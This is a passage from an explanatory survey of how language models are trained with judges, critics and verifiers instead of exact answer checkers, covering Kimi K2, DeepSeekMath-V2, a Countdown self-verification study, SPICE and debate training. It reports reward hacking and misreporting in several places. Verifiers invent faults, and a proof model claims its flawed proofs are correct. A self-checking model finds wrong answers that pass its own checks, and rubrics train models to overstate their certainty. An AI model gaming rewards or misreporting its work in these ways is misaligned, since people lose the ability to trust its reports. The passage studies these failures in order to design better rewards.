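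Using the latest attempts matters because K2's answers change during training. A critic trained only on older answers might miss new kinds of mistakes.

K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a public leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 blind votes. It also won 85.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, which another model judged. These are good results on tasks without verifiers, but they measure the whole model, so they don't show whether updating the critic helped.

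The rubrics may also have introduced a bias. They penalized phrases such as "I might be wrong" and rewarded direct answers, and Moonshot acknowledged that K2 could overstate its certainty as a result. More accurate verdicts on programs wouldn't remove that bias, because it comes from the rubrics. (Moonshot released a larger successor in July 2026, described in *Kimi K3* (2026).)

### Training a model to find faults in proofs

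A math answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong, and many proofs have no final number to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to judge whole proofs. They call it a verifier, but unlike a proof checker such as Lean, it can approve a bad proof.

They started with 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a mostly sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to describe a proof's faults and predict its score. If it used the required format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

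A verifier could still earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it invented the fault it cited. The experts therefore also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second verifier on those grades. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second's grade, so a correct score supported by an invented fault earned little or nothing.

On held-out proofs, the average grade for the first verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed just as accurate. But the second verifier gave those grades, and training had directly rewarded the first for high grades. Grades from experts would have been better evidence that the first verifier invented fewer faults.

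#### Rewarding an honest assessment

The researchers then trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the main reward. When this model had to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even if the verifier could easily find a flaw. They therefore made accurate self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

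Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the model's own score, and $m$ is a grade for the model's written assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. If the written assessment always gets full marks, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
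| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a failure always earns more than hiding it, but a correct proof earns much more than an admitted failure. The second row also shows that if the verifier misses a real flaw and gives the proof 1, a model that notices and reports the flaw loses 0.12. The reward measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, so it can train the model to repeat the verifier's mistakes.

#### Replacing the experts

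As the model's proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find. Shao and colleagues therefore had the verifier analyse each new proof many times, then checked each fault it reported with several further assessments. The lowest score a proof received became its label if enough analyses gave that score and most of the assessments confirmed the faults those analyses reported. If no reported fault survived the checks, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

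This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The researchers say its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure. The early human scores were therefore much more useful than their number might suggest, because the model learned from them how to label later data.

Repeated checking can catch flaws that the verifier notices only some of the time. In the hardest tests, the researchers ran 64 analyses of each proof. If each analysis independently has a 5% chance of catching a flaw, all 64 will miss it about 4% of the time. If the chance is 1%, that rises to about 53%. Extra analyses won't help if the verifier doesn't understand the flaw.

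The final model both wrote and checked proofs. With up to 16 rounds of revision, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's grading of its own work. The researchers report that it also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but that comparison is weaker because they scored it with their own verifier.

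These results are strong evidence that expert judgments can support a useful proof-checking loop. They don't show how much the second verifier contributed, because the final scores also benefited from a lot of computation.

### A task that is easy to check

He et al. cite DeepSeekMath-V2 to support the idea that models can reward themselves accurately without true labels. They note that its implementation differs from theirs, but the more important difference is that DeepSeek's verifier first learned from experts' scores, whereas their experiment used no such training.

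One test of self-verification used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 36, one solution is (5 + 7) × 3. Four different numbers can be arranged in 7,680 ways by varying the order, operators and brackets, but checking one expression takes only three calculations.

The researchers trained 1.7B and 4B Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. Each model wrote an expression, then answered a separate prompt asking whether the expression was correct. The model's verdicts probably set the rewards, since the researchers plotted them as the reward used in training, although one sentence in the paper suggests that a program with the true answers set the rewards.

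Both models became more accurate than they did with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the model's verdicts became less accurate as it found incorrect expressions that passed its own checks. The verdicts later recovered and stayed right more than half the time, while the share of truly correct expressions kept rising. Guessing can also be right half the time, so the rising share of correct expressions is better evidence that training worked.

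The result depended heavily on the model and the prompt. The 1.7B base model improved with only one of two checking prompts, the longer one, which told it not to look for a new solution and to reject malformed expressions immediately. A version already trained to follow instructions improved with both prompts, from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

This experiment supports self-judging when a model can follow a short, exact checking procedure. It provides little evidence about self-judging on essays, which have no such procedure. Countdown also has a perfect checker, so a developer would have little reason to use the model's verdicts there outside an experiment.

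### Questions from documents the solver can't see

In *SPICE* (2025), the document-based system mentioned earlier, Liu, Jin and colleagues gave the proposer a document that the solver could not see. The document supplies the answer, so nobody has to label the problem.

Hiding the document from the solver makes the question difficult. Suppose the document gives the length of a bridge and the time a train took to cross it. The proposer can ask for the train's speed and calculate the expected answer from the text, while the solver receives only the numbers in the question. If the solver could also read the document, it might find a stated answer instead of reasoning.

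Averaged across several base models, SPICE raised scores by 8.9 points on mathematics tests and 9.8 points on general reasoning tests. When the researchers removed the documents and let the proposer write questions from its own knowledge, the solver still improved, but by less. This is useful evidence that the documents helped, because the proposer and solver could still train each other without them.

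Documents also bring in topics that the proposer might not have chosen. But if the proposer misreads a document, it can still write a wrong answer, and training will reward the solver for agreeing with it. An inaccurate document causes the same problem even if the proposer reads it correctly.

He and colleagues also describe methods that use documents without inventing questions. One rewards a model for reasoning its way to the next word of an existing text. Another has a model reconstruct an original text from its own output, such as a translation, and rewards it for accuracy. These methods can use huge amounts of text, but the next word an author chose isn't always the truest or the best.

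### Letting copies argue before a separate judge

In debate training, two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, and a separate judge chooses a winner. The copies learn through self-play to make arguments that win, with the judge's decision as the external signal.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between two copies of a model in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A judge may miss a mistake in a long argument but recognize it when an opponent points it out. Debate can therefore help if honest claims are easier to defend than false ones. But if the judge mostly rewards confidence, both copies will learn to sound confident, whichever answer they defend.

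In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to debate in front of a judge, another language model, which had to answer a question about a story without reading all of it. The debaters could read the story and quote from it. Training them to win raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points. Training single models to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve its accuracy.

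The comparison suggests that having an opponent helped, but the gain was small, and the task suited debate well because a quotation from the story could settle many disagreements. Two debaters arguing over which business plan would succeed may have no such passage to quote, and neither may know the answer.

### Essays and advice without a verifier

Developers still don't know whether correcting a judge on checkable tasks makes it better at judging essays or advice. Moonshot's method depends on this transfer. A direct test would be to train two copies of K2's critic, one with results from checkable tasks and one without, then compare their choices with blind human ratings of new essays. The comparison would need to control for length and confident wording.

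*Reward Engine* (2026), which studies open-ended tasks for models that use tools, suggests testing a reward before training with it. Its method looks for cases that the reward scores wrongly, repairs the reward, and reruns all the earlier cases to check that the repair caused no new errors. It then freezes the reward while the reward is in use. For an essay judge, the test cases could include essays padded with repetition.

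This should catch known weaknesses with little effort, but training can expose new ones after the tests end. Updating the judge during training might correct them, but it also changes the standard the model is learning to meet. Nobody has shown how to keep the standard stable and protect against new exploits without continuing to collect human judgments.

People's judgments are also limited, especially for advice, whose consequences may take months to appear and depend on facts the model never learned. A person might prefer a reassuring answer about a medical symptom to one that recommends an unpleasant test, even if the test would lead to better treatment. Training on immediate preferences would then reward the worse advice. Waiting for real outcomes could correct this, but it would be slow, and a bad outcome doesn't prove that the advice was bad.
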